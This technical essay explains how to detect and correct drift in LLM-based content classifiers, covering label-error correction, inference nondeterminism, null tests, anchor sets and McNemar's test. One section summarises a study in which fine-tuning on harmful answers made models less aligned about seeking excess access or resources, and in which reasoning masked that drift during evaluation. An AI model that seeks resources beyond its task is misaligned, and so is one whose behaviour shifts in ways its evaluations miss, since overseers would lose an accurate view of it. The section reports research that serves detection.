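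Some trends are too large or too regular for drift to explain. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses automatic classifiers to sort conversations with Claude. The share classified as personal rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A shift caused by a model update wouldn't reverse every Monday, and a slightly broader reading of "tax" wouldn't briefly multiply the count by eight. Comparisons between editions of the index are more vulnerable, because Anthropic also changed its sampling and added a classifier for this edition.

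A deliberate change of model can cause a much larger step than the one in the running example. Dobi and colleagues tested several models on items that policy experts had labelled. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher. The gap in false positives would probably be smaller on ordinary content, which is easier to classify than a typical test set. But a team that switched between these models without re-measuring their error rates could not meaningfully compare the figures on its chart from before and after the switch.

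### From counts to research findings

Researchers often use the labels in a regression, for example to test whether posts by one group contain more hate speech than posts by another. The results can be misleading even when the labels are highly accurate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

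If a classifier wrongly flags two groups equally often, the errors mostly blur the difference between them, but if it wrongly flags one group more often, the errors themselves look like a difference. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. Drift relates the errors to time, and so to anything else that changed over the same period.

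In September 2025, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* how often label errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as recognising humour or hate speech. They ran 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

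For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong if the regression showed a significant difference that the human labels did not show, missed one that the human labels did show, or reversed its direction.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
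| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Found such a difference, but in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so it is the average of the first row and the sum of the next two rows. It was about 31% for the strongest models tested. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the tiny Llama model but produced just as many false ones.

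The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for some models on humour to over 65% on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Better labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but the risk was still 16% on one task where the labels had an F1 score, weighted by class, of 96%. Results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 were the least reliable.

These percentages are approximate, because the regression on human labels is itself an estimate and a second team of human annotators would also have reversed some borderline results. Baumann and colleagues tested for this and found their estimates largely stable. The models they tested are also old by now. The risk fell as models improved, but slowly among the better ones, from 36.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 31.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. It is probably lower for the best models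 of late 2026, but we can't determine from this experiment by how much.

### A model change in the middle of a study

Baumann and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of classifier. For 69.7% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false finding, even with only the seven best models. The study varied the model and the prompt, not the date, so its 31% does not estimate the harm from drift. Successive versions of one model may differ less, but a finding that depends on the choice of model may not hold after an update.

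In that experiment, the same classifier labelled both groups in every comparison. When a provider updates a model halfway through a study, the two groups may get different classifiers. How much this matters depends on the order in which the researcher labels the texts. If the order is random, both groups get the same mixture of labels from the old and new models, and the update can't create a difference by itself. If the researcher labels texts as they arrive and compares the months before and after a new law, the whole effect of the update becomes part of the measured difference.

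A larger sample makes this worse. If the law in the running example changed nothing, drift alone would produce a false difference in flag rates. With 10,000 posts from each period, that difference is 1.2 standard errors, which a researcher would dismiss as chance. With 100,000 posts from each, it is 3.8 standard errors, which most journals would accept as strong evidence. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) borrows the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for results like this.

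Researchers who have stored their texts can remove the false change between the two periods simply by labelling all the texts again with one version. That version's errors remain in both periods, and correcting them takes human labels.

### Correcting the total with human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones. The machine labels give a precise but biased average, and the human labels measure the bias. Let ŷ be the classifier's label and y the human label, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With N posts in total and n of them, chosen at random, also labelled by people, the estimated prevalence is

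$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_j - y_j\right)$$

Suppose people label 10,000 of the posts written after the update. In a typical sample, 100 posts break the rules, and the classifier flags 91 of them along with 69 that don't. It flags 160 posts instead of 100, an overcount of 60 in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from the overall flag rate of 1.6% gives the true prevalence of 1%. The team can make this correction without knowing the classifier's recall, its false positive rate, or how the model works.

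The margin of error comes almost entirely from the human sample, because the average over 10 million machine labels has hardly any sampling error. With the same 10,000 human labels, the margin depends on how the team uses them:

| Use of 10,000 human labels | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.20 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.17 |
| The same, with the machine labels given less weight | ±0.14 |
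| Human labels concentrated on flagged posts | ±0.07 |

The basic method gains little here because the classifier makes nearly as many mistakes as there are violations. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by multiplying the machine labels' contribution by a weight, λ, chosen to minimise the margin. A weight of 0 removes the machine labels' contribution, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight in this example is about 0.57.

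The last row of the table uses design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose. Researchers may choose some texts for human labelling more often than others, provided they know each text's chance of selection and no text has a chance of zero. They then weight each correction by one over that chance, so the correction for a post with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. A random sample of 10,000 posts contains only about 160 flagged ones. If the team instead reviews about 2,100 flagged posts and 7,900 others, its estimate is as precise as one from roughly 70,000 randomly chosen human labels alone.

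The method also works for regressions, and it remains valid however biased the machine labels are. Keeping the model's probabilities as well as its final labels helps, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can substantially affect the precision of the corrected regression.

### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections on their hypotheses. When they used machine labels alone, or simply replaced some with human labels, they got false findings in 30% to 38% of the cases without a real difference. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate sharply. A related method, confidence-driven inference, sends people the texts that the model is most likely to have mislabelled. It lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

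The corrected analyses missed real differences more often than analyses that simply mixed the two kinds of label, by up to 60 percentage points. The reason is that 100 human labels can establish little, not that the formulas are flawed. An uncorrected analysis of 100,000 machine labels looks far more certain than it should. Even the margin of ±0.17 in the example above is too wide to detect a real rise in prevalence from 1.0% to 1.1%.

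Surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. This seems to contradict the theory behind *PPI++*, in which adding machine labels with a well-chosen weight is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. But Baumann and colleagues tested other correction methods, with at most 1,000 human labels, so the theory's large-sample results may be a poor guide. A researcher with a few hundred human labels should probably analyse them alone first, then check whether adding machine labels narrows the interval.

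### Why the correction has to be renewed

A correction estimated from a human-reviewed sample applies only to the classifier that labelled that sample. The old classifier overcounted violations by 0.395 percentage points. If the team subtracts that figure from the new flag rate of 1.603%, it gets a prevalence of 1.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06% to 1.36%. The interval excludes the true value of 1%, so the team would report a false increase.

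The human labels may still be good. If only the classifier has changed, the team can run the new version on the posts that people have already labelled and measure the overcount again, at almost no cost. The team needs new human labels if the incoming posts have also changed or if reviewers now apply a different standard. New labels are hard to avoid for a live stream, because future posts had no chance of being in the original sample. The method of Egami and colleagues requires every text to have some chance of being sampled, so it fits a fixed archive better. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends repeating the comparison with human judgments regularly, since a particular model version may not remain available.

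The correction also has to match the period it is used for. Suppose the update arrives in the middle of a month and the team draws its human-labelled sample evenly from the whole month. Subtracting the average overcount of 0.499 percentage points gives the right prevalence for the month as a whole. But if the team subtracts it from each half separately, prevalence seems to rise from 0.90% to 1.10%, although it was 1% throughout. To avoid this, the team needs a separate correction for each version of the classifier, so it has to know when the update happened.

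## Telling drift from ordinary noise

A team has to measure its classifier's errors again after an update, so it needs to recognise when the classifier has changed. A few changed labels don't prove that it has, because an unchanged classifier also labels some items differently from one run to the next.

### Sampling

If a model samples its label at temperature 1, two runs disagree 18% of the time about a comment with a 90% probability of "toxic". Sampling at temperature T divides the margin by T, so the disagreement falls to 8% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.3. Lowering the temperature doesn't help when the margin is exactly 0, because two runs still disagree half the time at any temperature above zero.

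Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, ten times each. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same letter at least nine times on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 50% at temperature 1. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so on 98% and 94% of questions respectively. At temperature 1, the 8B model's accuracy varied between runs by a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, so steady accuracy does not show that individual answers are steady. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labelled texts from 14 annotation studies ten times. Labels generally changed more often in the harder studies, though the increase was much larger for some models than for others.

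### The batch effect at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

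The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits of each number. Suppose it keeps three and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and repeats this twice, for a total of 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a very large number of these additions.

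The order of the additions depends on how many requests other customers send at the same moment, because a server handles requests in batches to keep its chips busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with the sum of a, b, c and d. If a request is alone in its batch, some of the chip's processing units would sit idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each unit has whole sums to work on and adds a, b, c and d in order. The totals can differ in the last digit. That difference passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the scores of the label tokens. If "toxic" and "non-toxic" were almost tied, this can reverse their order and change the comment's label.

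*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models on NVIDIA chips repeat their results exactly, apart from a few operations that are now rare, but that changing the batch size (the number of requests processed together) alters the results. A different chip or software version can alter them too. The variation looks random to customers because they can't see the other traffic. Thinking Machines Lab found that the popular explanation, that a chip's processors finish in an unpredictable order, is rarely the cause, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

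### How often answers change

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They also report a gap of about 70% between a hypothetical best case, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and a hypothetical worst case, which counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

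In the task most like two-label classification, models had to decide whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of these questions, and Mixtral 8x7B did so on 84.8%. The figures for college mathematics were 50% and 7%. Longer replies were less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical across runs, which fits the batching explanation.

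Those models are old, but the effect persists in current serving software. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities behind the answers. They ran each test question 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, in batches of 2 to 16. A token's probability hardly varied if it was near 0 or 1, but varied substantially if it was between 0.2 and 0.8. The scores themselves varied about equally in both cases, so the difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two labels, a small change Δm in the margin changes the probability p by about

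$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m$$

A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.1 points. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across four kinds of chip and across Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. So if one model's answers are less stable than another's, it is probably because more of its items have probabilities near 50% or because its answers are longer.

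### One-token labels and models that reason first

For a one-token label at temperature zero, the range from 0.2 to 0.8 overstates the risk. A comment with a 70% probability of "toxic" keeps its label unless that probability drops by 20 points, and batching rarely moves it that far, so only near-ties are at risk. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in mathematics and programming answers, usually where the top two candidates were close. A one-token classifier takes only one such step per comment.

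A model that reasons before choosing a label may generate hundreds of tokens. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, a 500-token chain of reasoning has a 92% chance of changing somewhere, and the model continues from different text after that point. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but some lead to a different label.

Answer length may matter more than temperature. At temperature zero, Mixtral 8x7B repeated its answer in all ten runs on only 7% of the college mathematics questions. In the one-letter test by Pinhanez and colleagues, it was consistent on 98% of questions at temperature 1. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions, servers and definitions of consistency differed.

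### Batch-invariant computation

Serving software can remove the batch effect through *batch-invariant* computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies to a prompt about Richard Feynman, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, so repeated runs can agree even above temperature zero.

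How much repeatable output slows a server depends heavily on the setup. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed its whole batch by 56%, which gives a host little reason to offer the option. More recent systems lose less speed. Xin and colleagues reduced the time per output token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from building batch invariance into the model's software.

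A team that relies on such a mode should test it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete lists of token scores, digit for digit, under different batch sizes and other server conditions. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes failed some on Gemma 3 4B. A difference in the last digit seldom changes a label, so these failures matter less for classification than for work that needs identical output.

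Routine maintenance can change labels even when the model interprets the instruction as it did before. The repeatability guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give does not extend to other chips or software versions, and a change in either can switch an item's label when two labels score almost equally. If a rerun changes no labels, a team may overlook this and assume that every label change after an update reflects a new interpretation.

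### The noise floor and the null test

The *noise floor* is the disagreement between two runs of an unchanged classifier on the same items. A team measures it with a *null test*, which compares the two runs exactly as if they came from different versions.

Suppose the old version flags an item with probability p and the new one with probability q. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves

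$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

The disagreement between versions, minus the average disagreement each version shows with itself on a rerun, equals the average squared change in the items' probabilities. Both versions need a null test because an update can change how much the labels vary between runs as well as how the model judges items. For example, the Mistral judge that gave 93% of proposals the same score was also far more repeatable than its predecessor.

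### An example: 1.0% against 1.3%

A team labels 10,000 test items twice with the old version, and 100 labels differ, or 1.0%. Two runs of the new version differ at the same rate. Between a run of the old version and a run of the new one, 130 labels differ, or 1.3%.

Of the 130 labels that differed among 10,000 items, about 100 would have differed without the update, so the team can't attribute the full 1.3% to it. The other 30 could come from 30 items that switched completely, from 230 items whose probability of a flag rose from 32% to 68%, or from chance. Counts of this size vary by about 10 from run to run, and the difference between two of them varies by about 15. A gap of 30 is therefore about two standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence of a change. On 1,000 items, the counts would be about 10 and 13, too close to distinguish from noise. The next section covers formal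 tests.

The direction of the changes can settle much more. Here are the null test and two possible updates, both of which change 130 labels:

| Comparison | Gained a flag | Lost a flag | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | 52 | 48 | +4 |
| Update A | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| Update B | 107 | 23 | +84 |

Random noise adds flags about as often as it removes them, so among 130 changed labels the net change is typically about 11 in either direction. Update B's net gain of 84 flags is more than seven times that, as the team would expect if all 230 items had become more likely to be flagged. If the test items resemble the posts on the platform with 10 million posts a day, update B would add about 84,000 flags daily. Update A may have had no effect, or it may have changed the weight of different criteria so that some items gained flags and others lost them.

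The direction of the changes is especially useful when the drift is small. If 5% of the 10,000 items each become 10 percentage points more likely to be flagged, the classifier is expected to flag 50 more items. The expected number of disagreements rises only 5 above the noise floor, because the excess depends on the square of the change. A team that only counts changed labels would therefore probably miss this drift. It still needs that count alongside the net change, because the net change doesn't reveal the swap between "Did you even read the docs?" and "This function is garbage".

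### Drift at known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan tested this kind of measurement on drift of known strength. Kaplan asked two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, 30 questions about self-interested tendencies, such as seeking more access or resources than a task needs. Each question had six wordings. A larger Llama model, unchanged throughout, labelled each reply as aligned or not. A second set of 30 questions covered acceptance of human oversight, and 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording, tested whether the models would refuse.

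For the null test, every version of each model answered every question twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the share of aligned answers about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, but the differences went in both directions and averaged close to zero. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift by training the models further on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The "dose" was the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan always compared the results with those of a model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from that of extra training.

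The study also divides the noise by source. When the judge labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of its labels stayed the same. Depending on the comparison, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the tested models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest reflected real differences between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. The judge's constant biases also tend to cancel when it rates both versions, but only if the judge doesn't change.

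### A drift that reasoning hid

The table shows how far the share of aligned answers about self-interest moved, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

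The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but gave aligned answers far less often when reasoning was off. Measurements of Qwen's internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful answers in training rose, so the training had changed the model in a way that didn't show in its replies when reasoning was on.

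In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of it, though Kaplan is less certain of that result. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning restores some of the influence of the model's original safety training.

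A classifier team should test with the reasoning setting it uses in production, and test again if it changes. A cut in default reasoning effort, like the one Anthropic made in Claude Code in March 2026, could expose differences that an earlier test missed.

Little can be inferred about ordinary updates from the sizes of these effects, because Kaplan used two small models, changed them deliberately, and did not test any provider's update. The questions were also about a model's conduct, not about labelling other people's texts. The null test and the separation of noise sources carry over to classifiers, but it is unknown whether reasoning would hide a change in how a model interprets "toxic".

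### Noise that more items do not remove

The unmodified Qwen model's results also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which are separately started copies of the serving system. If a whole run comes out slightly high, adding more items to that run doesn't help. Let D be the noise floor, n the number of items, and τ the standard deviation of the shift that all items in a comparison share. If the remaining noise is independent between items, the net change in the flag rate has a standard deviation of

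$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{D}{n}}$$

With a noise floor of 1%, independent noise contributes 0.10 percentage points at 10,000 items and 0.01 at a million. But if the shared shift is also 0.10 points, the total falls only from 0.14 to 0.10, however many items the team adds. To reduce it further, the team has to repeat the whole comparison at different times and, where possible, on different servers. Two runs in quick succession on one server may share the same shift, so a null test based on them can underestimate the noise floor.

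This affects Kaplan's reasoning-on comparisons, which used different server instances, so changes of 1 or 2 points there mean little. The reasoning-off comparisons didn't have this problem, and the 30-point drift is far too large for server differences to matter. The evidence that the servers differed is also thin, because the differences were no longer statistically significant once Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position.

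Items in the same run can also share noise. In one case, a rerun changed every label in a batch of 50 texts classified by Claude Sonnet 5. Those 50 changes are closer to one observation than to 50, and a team that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

A shared shift counts as drift if it lasts and as noise otherwise. If a provider randomly sends requests to two groups of servers that give slightly different labels, the results will vary between runs. If the provider then retires one group, the results settle at the remaining group's level, and the same small difference becomes drift.

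## Measuring a change on a fixed set of items

A stream of posts changes from day to day, so a team that compares this week's flags with last week's can't separate drift from data shift. It can do so by running both versions of the classifier on the same items, known as an *anchor set*. *Who Drifted* defines this as a fixed set with frozen human labels, which the team draws before monitoring starts and never uses for calibration. Since the items and labels stay the same, the classifier has changed if its error rates on the set move by more than run-to-run noise can explain.

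### Choosing the items

Most of the set should be random posts from the live stream, because they show directly how an update would affect the platform. But a random sample contains few violations. On the platform with 10 million posts a day, 10,000 random posts include about 100 that break the rules, and a rise in recall from 90% to 91% means catching one more. The team therefore needs to add violating posts on purpose.

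The violating posts in the fixed set shouldn't come from the old classifier's flags. The old version has 100% recall on those posts because it caught them all, so a new version can only match it or look worse. User reports avoid this flaw but over-represent the violations that users notice. A better method is the weighted sampling used in design-based supervised learning, with suspicious-looking posts given a higher chance of selection.

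Borderline items are also useful, because they change label most often. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model ten times on about 12,000 exam questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. Little more than half of the questions remained, but they included 86% of the flips that one compressed version of the model produced on the full set, and 89% of those that another produced.

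A set of only borderline items would be risky, though, because most of the negative flips Ma and colleagues found were on items with fully consistent labels. Handpicked items can also exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang built an anchor set of 48 research proposals, half of them chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on these anchors, but on the wider pool the difference was 0.11 and could have been zero.

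### Keeping the set useful

The team has to keep the anchor set away from anyone who is tuning the instruction and give them a separate set of items to work with. If someone rewords the instruction until the old model labels the anchors correctly, the old model's score on them will be too high. The next model's score won't be inflated in this way, so the update will look worse than it is.

Anchor sets also become outdated. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) assumes that a test set is out of date and has to be updated continually. An old anchor set can still show that the classifier has changed, but it becomes less reliable for estimating the effect on live posts because it lacks newer content, such as an insult that became popular last month. The team could replace a tenth of the random items each quarter and run the current classifier on both the outgoing and incoming items to avoid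 mistaking the effect of the replacement for drift.

### McNemar's test

Suppose an update produces b negative flips and c positive flips among n items, so that accuracy changes by (c − b)/n.

If the update made the classifier neither better nor worse, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between c and b would then have a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the team can compute

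$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. McNemar published this test in 1947, using the square of z.

The invented forum's update had 120 negative and 150 positive flips among 10,000 comments. That gives z = 30/16.4, or 1.8, so the gain of 0.3 percentage points could still be due to chance. If the team had tested the two versions on separate samples of 10,000 comments, the same gain would have given a z of only 1.2. Testing both versions on the same items is more precise because neither version can score higher by getting easier items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" improvement in precision and recommends it wherever practical.

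When there are few flips, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does so below 25 flips. For example, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as eight negative flips and one positive is 3.9%.

The team can run the same test on flags without human labels by counting the items that gained a flag and the items that lost one. For the previous section's two updates, z is 7.4 for update B (107 flags gained, 23 lost) and 0.2 for update A (66 gained, 64 lost). To check whether update A swapped labels between items, the team needs at least two runs of each version. With two runs of each, it can randomly shuffle each item's four labels between the versions many times and count how often the excess over the noise floor is at least as large as in the real data.

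Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided form of McNemar's test to check whether compression made a model less accurate. Rerunning the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, or moving it to other hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of about 25,000 answers without a significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of answers with almost no change in accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, a drop that would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. A limit on flips alone would not have distinguished the two versions. Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a loss of 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for it is weak. They accepted a significant result from any one of three tests, and one of the three was not significant.

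### Labelling only the disagreements

If both versions give a post the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the post doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. People therefore only need to label the posts on which the versions disagree.

Suppose the team on the large platform runs both versions on 100,000 random posts. About 1,000 of them break the rules, though the team doesn't know which. The versions disagree on 328 posts, and human reviewers find the following:

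| Disagreements | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 20 newly caught | 10 newly missed |
| Innocent posts | 50 no longer flagged | 248 newly flagged |
| Total | 70 | 258 |

Accuracy has changed by (70 − 258)/100,000, or −0.19 percentage points, with a z of −10.4. The team would have got exactly the same figure by labelling all 100,000 posts. The false positive rate rose by about 0.2 points, since there are 198 more wrong flags and nearly all the posts are non-violating. But the team can't work out the change in recall without knowing how many violating posts there are. It also doesn't learn the level of the false positive rate or recall, so it still needs a fully labelled core for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

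Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, calculates how much labelling this saves. If the versions disagree on a share ρ of items, the variance of the difference is about ρ per item, so measuring the change in accuracy to within ε takes a number of items proportional to ρ/ε². Only a share ρ of those items need human labels, so the number of labels is proportional to ρ²/ε². This reduces labelling by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 300 in the example. In Balachandran's experiments, where the versions disagreed more often, audits that needed labels took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen posts. The largest models tested had only 1.4 billion parameters, but the argument doesn't depend on model size.

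*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) used this idea in software for testing new models, on the assumption that unlabelled items are cheap and human labels are expensive. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Musgrove and colleagues that cut human review by more than 90%.

A team can combine this method with an anchor set by having people label every item in a core set and keeping a much larger reserve without human labels. The team stores the old version's labels for the reserve before the provider retires that version. When a new version arrives, reviewers look only at the reserve items whose labels changed, preferably without knowing which version gave which label.

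### How many items a small change needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a change of size δ. At 5% significance with an 80% chance of detection, it comes to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

Here V is the variance of the difference for a single item. To detect a false positive rate rising from 0.5% to 0.7%, δ is 0.002, and the team needs innocent posts. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the two variances add up:

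$$V = 0.005 \times 0.995 + 0.007 \times 0.993 \approx 0.0119$$

This gives about 23,400 innocent posts for each version. If both versions label the same posts, and a share g gains a flag while a share l loses one, the variance is

$$V = g + l - (g-l)^2$$

With 0.25% gaining a flag and 0.05% losing one, as in the example above, V is about 0.0030 and the team needs about 5,900 posts. The number depends heavily on how many labels change in both directions:

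| Gain a flag | Lose a flag | Innocent posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | none | 3,900 |
| 0.25% | 0.05% | 5,900 |
| 0.45% | 0.25% | 13,700 |
| 0.70% | 0.50% | 23,500 |

The rate rises by 0.2 points in every row. In the last row, the two versions never flag the same innocent post, so using the same posts for both has no advantage. Run-to-run noise adds flips in both directions, which moves a classifier down the table.

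With 500 innocent posts, which many teams would consider a respectable test set, McNemar's exact test would detect the change less than once in 500 tries. The old version is expected to flag 2.5 of the posts wrongly and the new version 3.5. Only one or two posts would change label, and the test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance. For an 80% chance of detection, the false positive rate would have to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, which on this platform means 156,000 extra wrong flags a day. Even Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 questions for new evaluations is based on detecting a difference of 3 percentage points.

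Measuring a change in recall takes fewer items, but they are harder to find. To detect a rise from 90% to 91%, with 2% of violating posts newly caught and 1% newly missed, the team needs about 2,350 violating posts. A random sample would need 235,000 posts to include that many.

### Related items and repeated runs

These sample sizes assume that the items are independent. Comments from one discussion often share a topic and a style, so an update that flips one may flip the others too. If items come in groups of m, and the correlation between two items in the same group is r, the variance grows by a factor known as the *design effect*:

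$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With ten comments from each discussion and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 5,900 comments give about as much information as 2,100 independent ones, so the team would need about 16,500. When Miller allowed for such groups in a reading test with many questions about each passage, the margin of error tripled. A team can calculate the correct margin from the data by treating each discussion as one unit. Choosing one comment from each of many discussions avoids the problem.

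Results from repeated runs of the same item are also correlated. If a team runs 1,000 items ten times each and enters all 10,000 results into McNemar's test, it will be far too confident in the outcome. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 programming tasks 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs gave barely more information than one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* counts the six wordings of each question as one unit for the same reason. Such mistakes seem to be common, since that paper cites an estimate that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

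A team that runs each item several times should average the results for each item and then compare the averages. This reduces the noise in the answers but not the noise from the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for many pairs of models and found that noise in the answers was usually larger. On a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if their scores were treated as coming from separate tests. Comparing the models problem by problem lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. A classifier that outputs a one-token label at temperature zero has much less noise to remove, so its team should spend the money on more items instead of repeated runs.

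### Mistakes in the human labels

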